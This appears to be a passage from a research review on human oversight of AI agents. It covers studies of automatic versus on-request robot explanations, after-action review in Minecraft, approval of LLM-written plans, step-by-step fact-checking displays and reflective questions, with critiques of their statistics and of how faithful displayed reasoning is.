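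*Communicating trust-based beliefs and decisions in human-AI teams* (Dumitrescu, 2024) reports that trust and satisfaction were higher with the live charts in a comparison of 46 people. The thesis comes from the same student project, so it is not independent confirmation. Dumitrescu chose charts with added text partly because a 2021 study by Szymanski and colleagues found that users preferred visual explanations but performed better when these included text.

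A fair test of graphics against text would show one group a diagram of the agent's reasoning and give another group the same reasoning in sentences. Neither the Delft experiment nor the earlier experiments that varied the form of an explanation did this. In the Minecraft experiment, the status phrase contained much less information than the decision tree. Rajabiyazdi's graph and decision rules also gave students different information about the model.

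### Explaining automatically or on request

Operators who can ask for explanations do not have to read one for every decision. Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, compared explanations given on request with automatic ones in a simulated search of a collapsed building. The 60 participants watched the robot's video feed and marked victims, blocked paths and new openings on a paper map. They could also exchange text messages with the robot. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and wrote its messages from prepared phrases. The robot sometimes left its planned route because debris was in the way or it had found a gap in a wall.

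The researchers assigned 15 people to each of four groups:

- **Always:** the robot explained changes of route without being asked, and answered further questions.
- **On request:** the robot explained only when the participant asked.
- **On request with practice:** the same, but participants had practised starting the conversation during training.
- **Never:** the robot gave status updates but no explanations.

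The groups did not differ significantly in the share of victims they marked correctly (p = 0.73), the accuracy of the blockages and openings on their maps (p = 0.14), workload (p = 0.42) or trust. When the groups were compared in pairs, maps were more accurate in the "always" group than in the group that had practised asking (p = 0.02). A Bonferroni correction for the six possible pairs would raise that p-value to 0.12. The "always" group did not do significantly better than the group that never received explanations.

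Chiou and colleagues nevertheless recommend that robots offer explanations without waiting for a question. They point out that asking takes effort, because the person has to realise what is missing, write the question, send it and watch for the answer. In pilot tests, most people who had to ask for information did not do so. With practice, people asked more questions about the robot's location and progress, but not more "why" questions. Participants in the Australian vehicle task likewise chose the full display on fewer than half of their missions.

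The recommendation also relies on a statistical model in which a moderate number of explanations was associated with better performance and more accurate maps. If the model used simple counts, the best results came at about one explanation per 20-minute mission. The model counted only answers to "why" questions, not the explanations the robot gave automatically. People who asked one good question may also have been paying closer attention than people who asked none.

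The explanations may have made little difference because participants could usually see the debris or the gap in the video. The robot also made no mistakes, so the experiment could not test whether explanations help people notice a bad decision.

### Reviewing the agent's behaviour afterwards

Showing explanations after the task avoids interrupting it. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that does this in Minecraft. After building a house with an agent, the person can replay the session from both viewpoints in two synchronized videos. Marks on the timeline show when the agent made decisions, and a chat window lets the person ask the language model GPT-4 about them.

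For instance, the video might show the agent chopping wood when its partner already had enough for the whole house. The person could ask which phase of its decision tree the agent was in at that moment. Once the person knew the rule that kept the agent chopping, they could work around it next time.

GPT-4 generates the chat answers from a written description of the agent, a log of the session and the time currently showing on the video replay. It has no access to the video itself. If the log omits the agent's information about its partner's wood, GPT-4 may give a plausible guess instead.

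Gu and colleagues propose testing the tool over three building sessions. They would introduce faults into what the agent perceives, decides or does, and participants would have to work out why it behaved unexpectedly. This would be more demanding than the Overcooked test, where players who saw the agent's small decision tree between rounds scored no better than those who took a break. Reviewing the agent's reasoning after a mission may be more useful when there is a fault to find, but it can only help with the next mission.

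### Approving a language model's plan

Agents built on language models often write a plan before they act, which gives the user time to check it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. An agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a numbered plan in text and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. Three of its plans were flawless, and three had defects. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already an old model by 2025, and newer ones plan much better.

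The researchers varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could check and change each action. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to the correct result. On average, those who could not edit the plans trusted about 87% of the flawless plans and about 87% of the defective ones, so they apparently could not tell the two apart.

Participants who could edit the plan did no better. In all four groups, trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time. Someone who trusted all six original plans would have scored the same. This measure is a little harsh, since a defective plan could still work. For example, the agent carried out the credit card task correctly 78% of the time without help, although the researchers had rated its plan as medium quality.

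The currency plan is a clearer case of misplaced trust. It combined two transactions in one step, but the agent carried out only one, so the unedited plan always failed. Yet 80% to 89% of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it.

The table shows how often the agent achieved the correct result in three of the tasks and on average.

| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Edit plan | Check actions | Both |
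|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Defective | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set alarms | Flawless | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip | Flawless | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing the plan helped in the currency task because the plan contained an error, although few people fixed it. The alarm plan had no error, and people who edited it sometimes broke it. Checking the agent's actions helped in the trip task, where the plan was sound but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. These three differences were significant, but neither kind of involvement reliably improved performance across all six tasks.

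He et al. also report that editing plans and checking actions both made the work more demanding. Editing plans affected ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and checking actions affected ratings of effort. Neither significantly changed participants' overall trust in the agent.

### Breaking a decision into visible steps

A plan that is hard to judge as a whole might be easier to judge in smaller pieces. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, tested this idea with 233 people who had to decide whether factual claims were true. GPT-3.5 broke each claim into three smaller ones. Another language model, Flan-T5, checked these against Wikipedia passages, and the system combined the answers into a final verdict. The verdict was right for seven of the ten claims.

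Participants first judged each claim from the same passages, then made a final decision after seeing the system's advice. One group saw only the verdict, while another also saw the three steps and the system's answer to each. The other two groups had to check each step themselves before seeing the system's answers, and one of them also had to rate how useful each passage was.

The paper reports accuracy for each claim. Separating the claims with right advice from those with wrong advice gives these averages:

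| What participants did | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the verdict | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| Also saw the system's steps | 86% | 24% | 67% |
| Checked each step first | 80% | 34% | 66% |
| Checked each step and rated passages | 74% | 32% | 62% |

Showing the steps made people more likely to accept wrong advice, apparently by making it more convincing, and did not help them accept right advice. When people were initially right and the system was wrong, those who saw only the verdict kept their answer 73% of the time on average, compared with 47% for those who saw the steps. Those who saw the steps also made fewer correct decisions, and both differences were significant.

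People who first checked each step rejected as much wrong advice as those who saw only the verdict, but they rejected more correct advice. Rating the passages increased their mental load and was associated with even fewer correct decisions.

He and colleagues divided the participants who had checked the steps into two halves by how accurately they judged them. The more accurate half got 70% of their final decisions right, compared with 58% for the other half. This difference may reflect general ability, since people who are good at checking small claims are probably good at checking large ones too. Even the more accurate half did no better than the average person who saw only the verdict.

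These results rest on only three claims with wrong advice, so other claims could produce a different pattern. The results also concern text, although a diagram of the same three steps could have the same persuasive effect.

### Questions that make people examine a plan

Designers can require people to think about the explanation instead of changing it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people plans and drafts that the language model GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. The drafts followed the plans, including the errors.

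Before giving their final assessment, participants saw one of four screens. One group was asked what assumption the AI had made in a step of the plan. A second was asked which step was the most critical and what would happen if it failed or changed. A third answered both kinds of question, and a control group just pressed a button to continue.

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans. They accepted significantly fewer than people who answered the what-if question (p = 0.008 after correction), but not significantly fewer than the control group. The experiment therefore supports the assumptions question over the what-if question, but gives weaker evidence that either is better than no question.

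Even the difference between the questions is uncertain. The reported effect size implies that the test treated each person's three faulty plans as independent results, the same mistake as in the missile-defence study. Ghosh and colleagues also ran a model that accounted for repeated answers from the same person. Its result is puzzling because people who answered the question about assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002), even though their average accuracy was the highest.

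The researchers may have reversed the codes for accurate and inaccurate answers in the model. The model also indicates that people were more accurate on the tasks with errors, but the averages show that they were less accurate. If the codes were reversed, the model favours the question about assumptions, including over the control group. The researchers would need to check the coding before anyone relied on either result.

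The questions did not significantly change overall workload (p = 0.39), so adding them may burden operators little. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful, but they accepted faulty plans most often with it. Choosing between the questions by user preference would therefore probably have favored the worse one.

The two questions differed in more than the type of thinking they required. One let participants choose from possible assumptions that GPT-4o wrote for each step, while the what-if question used a fixed template. Some of the suggested assumptions may have drawn attention to the error.

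### Whether the displayed reasoning is true

Displays for scripted agents usually show the rules or calculations that the agent actually uses, as the Minecraft decision tree and the graphs in the Australian vehicle task did. Mistakes that operators found in the display were therefore mistakes in the agent's own rules or calculations.

A language model's written reasoning does not come with this guarantee, because the model generates its reasons as text and they may not be what determined its answer. Suppose a model recommends a vehicle because it is first on the list, but the written reason is the vehicle's speed. The operator checks the speed, finds that it is correct and accepts the recommendation, without learning that it was based on the vehicle's position on the list. The same problem could affect the written reasoning in the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang.

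The trip-planning task in He and colleagues' experiment on plans shows that a correct plan can also be a poor guide to an agent's actions. The written plan was flawless, and 81% of the people who could neither edit it nor check the actions trusted it, but the agent then achieved the correct result only 6% of the time. The result does not explain why the model chose the wrong itinerary.

Explanations that a language model writes about another system can also be wrong. Gu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues in which a language model explained a robot's behaviour from its logs. The explanations were clear but not consistently accurate.

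Designers can make a display more trustworthy by building the agent so that the displayed steps produce its result. The fact-checking system calculated its verdict from the answers on the screen. A user who found a wrong answer had therefore found a real cause of the verdict, although the screen did not show how Flan-T5 had arrived at that answer. Even so, people who saw these steps rejected wrong advice less often than people who saw only the verdict.
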